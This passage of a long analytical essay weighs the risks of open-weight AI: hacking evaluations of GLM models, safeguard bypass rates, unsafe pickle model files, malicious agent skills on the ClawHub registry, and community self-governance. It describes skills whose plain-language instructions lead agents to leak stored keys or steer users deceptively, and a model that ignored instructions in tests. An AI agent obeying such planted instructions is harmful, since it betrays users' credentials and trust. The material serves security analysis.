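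The harder test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be unable to keep track of a long job.

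A long run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore pay for 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek's model was clearly the weaker of the two open ones, and more attempts don't help if they all fail at the same step. These are also the prices developers charge for using the models on their own servers, where they can still watch what customers do.

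AISI points out that the simulated network has no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack that works there could fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the tests may slightly understate what those models can do.

The lag of four to seven months means that closed models with GLM-5.2's hacking ability had already been on sale for months when it came out. The release made the same ability available without monitoring, user bans or any way to withdraw it. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well the companies selling closed models stop abuse, and on how much software the defenders had repaired in the meantime.

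### GLM-5.3 and its testers

AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open models came very close to repeating it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks, scoring 32 per cent on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, according to CAISI. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had held back for two weeks, followed at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview.

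*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could build *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to break in, from start to finish without human help. According to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a gap of six could easily be chance.

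Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but add that defenders can use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. The comparison with Claude most needs an outside check, because Anthropic was testing its own product. The claim about GLM-5.3's ability has better support. CAISI, in an assessment of 17 September that Fasano and colleagues quote, also ranked it as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's,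 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself advertised the ability. Axios reports that the company had trained the model on hacking exercises and reported a score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5.

Longer attacks remained difficult. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a nuisance for criminals too.

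The finding about safeguards matters most for beginners, who would not even need to find a copy of the model without its refusal training.

These tests make the reassuring estimate of 2024 out of date. At that time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders did keep better access for a few months in 2026, while Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Since August, anyone with enough hardware has had a model of roughly similar skill at building exploits. But the tests don't establish that the marginal risk is now high, because they don't measure what attackers choose to do or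 how fast defenders fix flaws.

### Whether attacks followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, made the most direct reply to the warnings. On 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published the weights, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought cyberattacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

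Lambert is right to treat the warnings as predictions that events can refute. If free weights of this quality quickly caused hospitals and power grids to fail, people would notice, whichever model the attackers had used. Thirty-nine days without such failures count against the most alarming forecasts.

They are much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in crime. Victims often discover a break-in late, and an attacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider. If GLM-5.3 had caused 13 additional serious break-ins in those 39 days, and investigators could identify the attacker's model in one case out of fifty, there would be about a 77 per cent chance (0.98<sup>13</sup>) that they had linked none of the 13 to GLM-5.3.

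Other observers also noticed a gap between what criminals could do with AI and what they did. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that AI good enough to write convincing scam messages has been available for years without transforming how attackers work. Skilled teams could already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, Saxe writes, so defenders have more to gain. Yet he still takes the risk from open models seriously. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents that do most of a break-in by themselves, on private machines where no company can see them. He expects the main change to come from help with many tasks at once, because few criminal businesses depend on any single task.

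In late October, soon after Lambert's article, people began to speak of "Black October" following a run of disclosures of critical software flaws, including one in GitLab, a site where programmers store code. Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He largely stood by what he had written but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it.

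The evidence so far doesn't justify blaming these events on free weights. Disclosing a flaw is different from exploiting it, and defenders will disclose more flaws when they look harder. Closed models can also cause serious incidents, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July.

Lambert also discusses an experiment in which staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser. They built a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it. This is stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because Firefox is real software with many users and a professional security team. Lambert argues that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, and that finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack. He is right, although criminals are already good at persuading people to click on links.

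Two kinds of record would best help settle the argument about hacking. For every serious break-in, investigators could note whether they found signs of an AI model and whether it was open or closed, then publish the totals, including the cases where they could not tell. Testers could run each new open model, on the day it is released, against widely used software, count the unrepaired, exploitable flaws it finds, and repeat the test some months later. If the count started small and fell quickly, that would support Lambert. If it stayed large, attackers would have a long time to use the same flaws, and a longer delay before publishing weights would look much more worthwhile.

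### What beginners can do

People worry about free models mostly because they could help beginners, since experts already had other means. But the tests of hacking ability are weak evidence about beginners. AISI's easiest tasks are ones that a person with some technical background could typically solve, and the institute gave them to models, not to people. A beginner using a high-scoring model might still do badly, because he may ask for the wrong thing or fail to notice a wrong answer. An agent that does the whole job would need less from him, so the long simulated attacks are more informative on this point than the short tasks.

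Reports from criminal forums are mixed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published the week after GLM-5.2's release, describes hackers on Russian-language forums already discussing how easily they could get the model to help them. Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access from one another could now build their own. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security thought that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was not very good, and that attackers' skill in using AI had "not caught up with the desire to do so".

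Hardware is another obstacle. Even compressed, GLM-5.3 is far too large for a laptop, so a beginner has to rent a large machine or settle for a much weaker model. Image models are small enough to run on a phone, and someone else has usually done the fine-tuning. These differences are probably the main reason free models have given unskilled people more power to make sexual deepfakes than to hack. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many of the people who make these are presumably students themselves, with no more training than the recipe student.

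Experiments with people have mostly been about biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from 2024, in which having a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. OpenAI ran one of them with GPT-4, a closed model. Neither result applies well to hacking in 2026, because models are far more capable now and a hacking agent can do the work itself, whereas a person still has to carry out a laboratory method that a model explains.

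Published cases of misuse will lean towards closed models even if most offenders prefer open ones. Saxe points to two cases that Anthropic published, one of them an espionage campaign, in which people directed AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Both involved Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic could describe them because it keeps records of what happens on its servers. Nobody can write such a report about a model running on someone's home computer. A shortage of published cases involving open models is therefore poor evidence that those models are harmless.

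A trial could avoid this problem by giving beginners a legal practice network to attack and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and the last an open model without refusal training. If 10 per cent of the internet group succeeded, about 200 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a rise to 20 per cent. The comparison between the two model groups would matter most for the argument about free weights. If both beat the internet group equally, AI would have made beginners more dangerous but openness would have added little, and restrictions on open models alone would be hard to justify. If only the open-model group did better, the closed companies' safeguards would be preventing misuse, and publishing the weights would remove that protection.

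## Insecure models and code passed on to beginners

Beginners can also cause harm without meaning to, and they are often the first people it hurts. Someone publishes an unsafe model file, someone else uses it in a tutorial, and a student who copies the tutorial loads it on a computer that holds his passwords. Sometimes an attacker planted the file, but often the danger comes from an outdated format or a setting that somebody changed to get rid of an error message.

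### How a model file can run code

A model's weights are numbers, but the file that holds them can contain more than numbers. For years, most people who trained models with PyTorch, a popular toolkit, saved them with *pickle*, a tool included with the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. For a model, the instructions might be to make a table with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, fill it with certain numbers and name it.

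Some objects are too complicated to rebuild this way, so the format also has an instruction that makes Python call a function. An attacker can use it to call a function that runs commands on the computer. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, so the attacker's command runs before the student uses the model. The model may then work normally, which gives the student no reason to suspect it.

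Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, avoids this because it has no instruction for calling a function. The file lists the name, size and position of each table, followed by the numbers themselves.

This protects only the loading of the weights. Some models have unusual designs that standard software can't run, so their makers put a small program in the same folder as the weights. The user has to turn on a setting called `trust_remote_code` to run it, and the program can then do anything the user can, whatever format the weights are in. A safe format also doesn't protect against a model trained to give bad answers.

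The recipe student had some protection by accident. He did his training in a borrowed notebook, so a hidden command would have run in a data centre and not on his laptop. It could still have stolen his Hugging Face publishing key if he had typed it into the notebook.

A tutorial's author chooses the model, the command that loads it and the protections to leave on, and everyone who copies the tutorial accepts those choices by running the code. If the author once set `trust_remote_code` because one model needed it, the setting may stay in the notebook after the author switches to a model that doesn't.

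### Flagged models in 5,040 projects

Hugging Face displays warnings from outside security companies on the pages of models with suspect files. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, investigated where such models go next. They took 16,977 models that one of these companies, Protect AI, had flagged by January 2026, and searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for the models in other places:

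| Where the team looked | Flagged models found there | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| GitHub projects that publish ready-made packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged ones | 136 | 419 models |
| Public demonstration apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 demonstration apps. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models and switched only four of them to the safetensors file format.

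The scanner flags unsafe contents, which an honest developer can produce too, so a flag doesn't mean that someone hid malware in the file. The model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues also concede that the scanner's automatic labels may be unreliable.

To see how people used the models, the team analysed 1,156 program files from 817 projects, excluding test files. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the flagged danger. Of these, 533 involved unsafe file loading. In 272 of those cases, the developer used a command with no protection to turn on, and in the other 261 the code omitted a protection or switched it off. None of the patterns the team extracted checked who had published a model or whether its file matched a known hash. When code did run a check before loading, the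 check usually determined which model to load or whether a copy had already been downloaded.

Some of the 261 may be safer than they look, because PyTorch has blocked dangerous pickle instructions by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Code that omits the setting is therefore exposed only on older versions. However, code from old tutorials now sometimes fails with an error, and a beginner who searches for a quick fix may find advice to turn the protection off.

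The warnings probably reach few of the people who run this code. A program fetches a model by name, so its user never has to visit the page that carries the warning. GitHub can alert a project's maintainers when the project depends on an ordinary software package with a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable system for models. They did not survey developers, some of whom may have seen a warning and judged the model harmless. A model's name in a program also does not prove that anyone ran the program or that an attacker exploited it.

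### What developers report, and what they fix

The same three researchers had earlier studied the problems that developers notice themselves. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, gathered more than 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. They trained software to pick out the ones about security, and it selected 312,868. They then read a sample of 753 closely and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of fix.

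| Where the problem or fix belonged | Problems counted | Fixes counted |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and set-up | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The columns don't match one to one, because a post could contain several problems and a software fix sometimes solved a model problem. Even so, the gap for models and data is large. Developers can usually fix a flawed package by installing a newer version, but they can't simply delete the fault from the weights of a model that leaks private data, so they reworded prompts or filtered the output instead.

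The team defines security broadly. The largest category, found in about a third of the posts, covers incompatible software that crashes or becomes unstable, which many developers would call a bug. But unsafe file loading came up 85 times. Developers suggested moving to safetensors, or loading pickle files only if the user deliberately allows it.

One discussion describes a typical beginner's mistake. Users of an image-generation program were starting it with an option that accepts connections from any computer, without understanding what the option did. The developer who reported the problem said this had exposed more than 1,000 machines to the public internet, where strangers could take them over.

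Public discussion also helped to stop an attack on Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in pictures. Attackers got into its release process and published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Users noticed that the published package didn't match the code on GitHub, and people on other projects found their own machines mining. Together they worked out what had happened in a thread with more than 150 contributions. This is good evidence that public scrutiny of code can help, though it depended on users who knew what to compare.

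### Add-ons for AI agents

An add-on for an AI agent can do even more damage than a model file, because the agent already has access to its user's accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, connects to services such as email, WhatsApp and calendars. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a typical installation also lets the agent run commands, use files and connect to the internet by default.

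OpenClaw's add-ons, called *skills*, are built around a text file that tells the agent in ordinary language how to do something, such as summarise a video. A skill can be dangerous without containing any program code, because the agent may follow a harmful instruction as readily as a useful one. People share skills through a registry called ClawHub, which OpenClaw enables by default. If the agent isn't sure which skill a user is asking for, it searches the registry and takes the top result.

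At first, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill in the registry required only a text file and an account more than a week old. Around the end of January, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then in the registry. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of them, or 12 per cent, were malicious, and that 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Their professional-looking instructions directed users to first install another program, which was designed to steal passwords and other private data. Another skill was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored keys to a stranger. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

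Other security companies published different totals. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February, all from twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The registry changed daily, and the companies sell protection against what they found. But they agree that hundreds of malicious skills got in, and the registry's owners don't dispute it.

Carelessly written skills were a problem too. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys. A well-meaning author can easily write such a skill, for example by telling the agent to put a key where others can read it.

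### What the registry changed

The registry first responded on 2 or 3 February by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink, a security news site. On 9 February, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the registry had also begun scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw said it would block skills rated malicious, leave suspicious ones available with a warning, and rescan all skills daily. It also said that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in plain English would not match any known virus.

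That caution was justified. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that nobody had blocked. One was so large that scanners were likely to skip it. Another was presented as a financial adviser but steered people towards products that paid its author a commission. This was dishonest, but the skill contained nothing that a virus scanner would recognise. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

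In June the registry began checking skills before publication. According to OpenClaw, an AI reviewer considers each skill's origin and history and the results of three scanners, including a new one from Nvidia. It then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and produces a card that describes what the skill does and who published it. Of 67,453 skills, it rated 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The registry had been removing malicious skills for months, so the low malicious count doesn't show that Koi had exaggerated.

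The scanners disagree widely. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the registry as it stood on 22 June, when it had 65,175 skills, almost twice as many as in March. Three scanners had each given a clear result for 61,990 of these, and they disagreed on 23,702. To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They marked any skill that deserved a human check, so a marked skill was not necessarily malicious. One scanner, based on a language model, caught 61 per cent of the marked skills, and the other two caught 22 and 25 per cent. The reviewers would also have marked about a quarter of the skills that all three scanners passed. These rates come from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

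Other users provide little extra checking. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 per cent of skills had no stars and no comments, though the median skill had 515 downloads. Most skills also involve sensitive access, and 58 per cent of the readable ones showed signs that the agent would run commands. Attackers in the February campaign had inflated their download counts, which a beginner might find reassuring. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied skills and added code for stealing passwords later, and that one family had 1.7 million downloads.

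The problem extends beyond one registry. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July and spread fake skills for coding agents. The original account was gone by 26 November, but the security company AIR found 487 public repositories still carrying the malware. Most were copies that other users had made, and 20 belonged to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered using a stolen key. Another marketplace still listed one of the skills and showed that it had passed three separate security audits.

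### Applications that an AI wrote

A beginner can now skip the tutorial and ask an agent to write a whole application. Suppose the recipe student asks for a website where his relatives can log in and share recipes. He logs in, adds a recipe and sees it appear. But the site might send his grandmother's address to anyone who changes one number in the URL, and he wouldn't notice because he tests the site only as a family member would use it.

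In the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected, one user complained that a program for generating applications had produced "old vulnerable codes" with a publicly known flaw. This is plausible because models learn from years of public code, which includes practices that good developers have since dropped. But we can't tell from one complaint how common such flaws are.

A useful measurement would start with applications that people have put online. Researchers could find out how each was built, get the owner's permission, and test it for a fixed list of faults. They would also need to compare the results with those for similar applications that beginners wrote by hand, since those were often insecure too. Testing short pieces of AI-written code is easier, but it misses faults in how the pieces fit together, such as a secure login page in front of a database that anyone can read.

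### Remedies that work without the beginner's attention

Lessons in secure habits can help, but the recipe student runs code he hasn't read, so he most needs remedies that work even if he never reads it.

| Remedy | Does it work if he isn't paying attention? | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer file format | Yes, once the publisher has converted the model | Programs supplied with the model, and bad answers |
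| Safer default setting | Yes, until he copies a line that turns it off | Dangers the setting doesn't cover |
| Automatic scan that blocks | Yes | Whatever the scanner misses |
| Scan result or warning on a page | No | Anyone who doesn't visit the page or ignores it |
| Maintainer's fix | Only if his software updates itself or the tutorial fetches the latest version | Old copies |

The safer format is the strongest remedy for the problem it addresses, because it removes the dangerous instruction without anyone having to detect it. It puts very little burden on honest publishers. But someone still has to convert each old file, and 20 of the 24 models derived from the flagged text classifier were still in the old format. A hosting site could convert the files and send the safe copy unless a user asks for the original.

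Safer defaults in a few places could protect many people. Nguyen and colleagues found that many toolkits rely on the same small set of commands to download and load models. If those commands blocked flagged files unless the user approved them, anyone running an old tutorial with the new version would be protected. Students would also see the warning in the notebook, where they are already looking.

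At least one of the three scanners flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that Xiong and Zhang compared, or 39 per cent. A user who sees warnings on that many skills will soon learn to click past them. Blocking every flagged skill would remove a great many useful ones, and having a person spend twenty minutes reviewing each would take about 8,000 hours. Blocking only the 446 skills that all three scanners flag would be manageable but would miss most of the danger. The registry's compromise of blocking the worst skills and labelling the rest is reasonable, but it leaves beginners to decide for themselves about more than a third of the skills they find.

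Limiting what an agent can access works even when the scan has missed something. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes two smaller agents related to OpenClaw that have stricter defaults. Users of either have to install the registry's software themselves, and one also restricts which commands may connect to the internet. An agent that can open only a folder of recipes can't hand over the passwords in a browser, whatever a skill tells it to do. But it also can't answer email, which is why many people wanted an agent, and a beginner who wants that will probably grant the access.

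## What safety practice exists in open-source and hobbyist communities

If volunteers already keep one another from doing harm, companies and hosting sites have less need to check them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA review one another's models, but the examples researchers have published are about quality and honesty. The most detailed account of volunteers trying to prevent harm is about a project that had obvious potential to cause it.

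### A deepfake project with a public statement on ethics

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven people who built, tested, moderated or used an open-source program for making deepfake videos, in which one person's likeness replaces another's. An anonymous Reddit user posted the original code, which was the first widely available face-swapping program, and the project's first leader copied it to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires any version they distribute to be released under the same terms.

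The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so it is probably close to a best case for self-governance. All eleven participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years of programming experience and two years of work on AI. A project leader forwarded the invitation to take part, which may have deterred members who disliked how the leaders ran the project.

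A prominent statement on the project's GitHub page lists the benefits of publishing the software, such as art, political commentary and learning about AI, and says the leaders refuse to support non-consensual, illegal or otherwise unethical uses. People who need help go to a chat server, where more than 500 users are often online, or to a message board. Moderators there ban, without further warning, anyone who even discusses sexual content, including consensual pornography. One leader did not object to pornography itself, but did not want to spend his time working out whether the person in a video had consented.

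Making a convincing deepfake took skill and much manual work, so refusing to help was a real obstacle. Leaders described banning people who had asked for help with forbidden videos, often after discussing the case in private. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one said, adding that people making such videos were not going to tell him.

One leader could see from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He used the reports to fix the program but tried not to read those parts, and he felt he couldn't stop those users anyway. Members also disagreed about which uses were wrong. Some thought it acceptable to make a sexual video of someone without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

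The leaders had considered building restrictions into the program, such as a filter that would recognise pornographic images and refuse to process them, or a visible or hidden watermark to mark each video as fake. Many participants saw no point, because anyone can remove such restrictions from open-source code. Some also disliked the idea of policing what people did on their own computers. One leader thought a filter would backfire because someone would make a *fork*, a copy of the project that other people develop separately, and users would move to it, away from the original project's guidelines and moderators.

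Whether he was right depends on how many people would find the fork. Suppose 100 people want to use the project to make sexual videos of someone who has not consented, and refusing to help them stops 20 while the other 80 succeed. If the project adds a filter, suppose everyone who finds an unfiltered fork succeeds, because nobody there refuses to help, and the rest give up. The filter then does good if fewer than 80 people find the fork and harm if more do. The leaders decided against a filter, so nobody knows how many would have found one. One participant thought a filter would stop many people, since those who want such videos mostly want only the result and only very good programmers could remove the restriction. That seems at least as plausible as the leader's fear. Like a filter, refusing help stops only people who can't manage alone, and the leaders thought that was worth doing.

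Members also dismissed a stricter licence. One said of the GPL, "There is no takesies-backsies." To change it, the leaders would have had to get consent from many anonymous past contributors or rewrite all the code. A moderator thought that giving up open-source status would "kill the project" by ending the free help it received. But the current leaders had chosen the GPL themselves, and Widder and colleagues note that one of them lamented his lack of control without mentioning his part in that choice. Members also appealed to Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and to the belief that deepfakes would spread anyway.

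The community adopted the rules partly because companies it depended on had punished it. After news stories linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its page behind a login, and Discord banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this. GitHub also required a code of conduct before it would lift the login requirement. According to the leaders, a rival project that linked to a pornographic website did not face the same restrictions.

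### Faults that openness exposes and uses it lets through

Widder and colleagues explain the project's difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Implementation harms* come from faults in the code, algorithm or data, and developers can fix them without changing what the software is for. *Use-based harms* come from what people do with software that works as intended, so better code does not remove them.

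A face-swapping program that distorts darker skin has an implementation fault. If the program is open source, anyone can run it, notice the problem and propose a correction, and the project's records show who wrote each line. One participant recalled a closed deepfake program whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it, which ran on users' computers. Other developers could have found the miner if the code had been open, as users of the Ultralytics package found one there.

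A student who uses an open-source face-swapping program to put a classmate's face into a pornographic video is using the program as designed, so fixing its bugs would only make the video more convincing. Openness gives him a working program he didn't have to build, and it doesn't let anyone see what he does with it. Companies can often see how their products are used. Google was able to decide not to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI after its employees protested, because it knew who the customer was and had a contract to end. Volunteers who release open-source code usually don't know who uses it and have no contract with those users.

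The two sources of harm overlap, since a program's design makes some uses easier than others. Still, the distinction explains why both camps can find evidence for their view of self-government. Communities can be good at finding faults in a program, but they have much less power over how people use it.

### What developers check

Most developers who build on other people's models say that safety matters to them. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers, surveyed another 86 people, and compared the participants' concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Only three of the 18 interviewees worked in open source, so the study mainly describes professionals, who have more support than hobbyists.

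In the survey, 97 per cent of respondents rated the safety of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, compared with 87 per cent for malicious use and 81 per cent for irresponsible or unintended use. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's answers, had the lowest average score of the eight concerns, yet it appeared in 30.9 per cent of the incidents in the database. Malicious use appeared in 27.7 per cent, and unreliable models in half. The database contains only incidents that the public notices and reports, so it probably misses many problems with data.

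The developers' precautions were uneven. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees mentioned testing their models for safety, but for some this meant trying a few randomly chosen questions. Only five described looking into a model's background, such as its research paper or test results, and three described examining the data behind it. Eight trusted that the companies supplying their models had followed good practice. One small team relied solely on a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office.

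Survey respondents rated a shortage of people and poor documentation as the biggest obstacles. They also said they lacked agreed tests and clear rules. One interviewee complained that his company banned "untrusted" software libraries without defining the word, so developers had to decide for themselves. A hobbyist has no company rule to interpret and has to judge a model from whatever its maker wrote about it.

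### Why model cards stay thin

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who had published generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub to find out why that documentation leaves out so much. Eight of the developers worked at least partly as individuals, and nine also let the team study their model cards. People who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most, so ordinary practice may be worse.

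Some developers doubted that anyone wanted the information. One, who makes models for creative writing, said that users skip the model card and ask him on Discord what the model does. Two others had worked on teams that wrote careful sections on bias and limitations and got little or no response from users. Asking the maker suits a hobbyist who wants a quick answer, but someone who finds the model a year later may get no reply.

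Other developers did not know how to measure the problems. One said he would report whatever was "easiest and most quantifiable", and thought bias and toxicity were too hard to measure because they vary between cultures. Another tested his model for bias in how it treated faces, because a standard test was easy to add to his code. He did not report how often the model made things up, because he rarely saw companies do so. The best section on risks among the projects in the study came from a team whose employer had an ethics department. The department tried to provoke offensive answers from the model and helped write up the results.

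Some developers had reasons not to disclose everything they knew. One had trained a model on copyrighted data and feared legal trouble if he described the data in detail. Another asked why anyone would "want to share their weaknesses".

Several developers thought the job belonged to someone else. One saw no need to report bias that came from a public dataset and supposed that other people might be checking it. Another's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card, disclaiming all liability. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. Developers who leave testing to the company behind the original model may therefore miss faults that their own fine-tuning introduced, and the people who download their models are even less likely to look for those faults.

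It is easier to fix these problems than to stop a determined abuser. A hosting site could run a short standard test on each new model and put the results on the model's card. Developers would not have to choose a test, and it would be harder for them to hide a bad score. Tang and colleagues suggest ready-made tests like this and public credit for good documentation. The credit might encourage developers who felt nobody was reading what they wrote.

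### What creative communities talk about

Safety takes up little of the conversation among people who use AI to make pictures, stories and videos. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, collected 122,506 Reddit conversations about AI from 80 creative forums, dating from April 2022 to February 2025. They read 900 of these closely, of which 810 were relevant:

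| Subject | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Making tools work | 372 |
| What models can and can't do | 125 |
| Ethics and responsible use | 93 |
| Sharing resources, methods and feedback | 80 |
| Other AI subjects, such as showing off pictures | 140 |

Of the 93 conversations on ethics, 36 were about AI's effects on jobs, creative work and education, and only 17 were about misuse and safety. In some of those 17, people complained that safeguards made the output worse or tried to get past them to produce restricted content. One writer complained that a chatbot's stock disclaimers took up as much as two-thirds of its creative writing.

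The team drew 150 conversations from each of six broad themes, so the shares in the sample may differ from those on the forums as a whole. When software sorted the full collection, roughly 4 to 8 per cent of conversations were about ethics in the months the study describes. If misuse and safety made up the same share of these ethics conversations as in the sample, they would account for about 1 per cent of all conversations.

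Interest in ethics rose after major events. The number of conversations about it rose from 70 in October 2022 to 276 in December, after the release of ChatGPT, and from 147 to 216 in early 2024, around the time of a controversy over deepfakes made with the voice generator ElevenLabs. Moderators could introduce rules at such moments, when members are already thinking about the problem.

People can also follow a norm without discussing it. For example, a forum that bans sexual deepfakes may have few conversations about them because the ban works. The study can't distinguish this kind of compliance from indifference, but it provides no evidence that hobbyists regularly talk one another out of harmful projects.

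### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers who can't watch what users do with a model can still forbid certain uses by attaching a use-restricted licence. These licences commonly require anyone who shares the model, or builds something with it, to include the same restrictions. If the recipe student had started from a model whose licence forbade harassment, his adapter would have needed to carry that condition too.

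*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all simply prohibit a use, sometimes with exceptions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that assembles such licences. Users choose whether the licence is for a model, source code or a finished application, accept ten compulsory clauses on matters such as deception, lawbreaking and malware, and can add any of 15 optional ones. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months.

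A sizeable minority of AI model licences restrict how the model can be used. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 per cent had a use-restricted licence and 61.5 per cent an ordinary open-source one. The use-restricted group was about 79,000 models, or fewer than 5 per cent of the total. An earlier count by some of the same researchers, from around the end of 2023, put the share at over 20 per cent, so these licences seem to have become relatively less common even as their number grew. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models had use restrictions, but Alibaba's widely adapted Qwen models did not.

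Licence restrictions often disappear when people reuse a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into 136,375 GitHub projects and compared each model's licence with the project's. By their rules, the project broke the model's licence in 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project. When a model had a licence written for AI, usually with limits on use, only 0.4 per cent of the links led to a project with a licence of that type. Most of the projects used a permissive licence, which allows almost anything.

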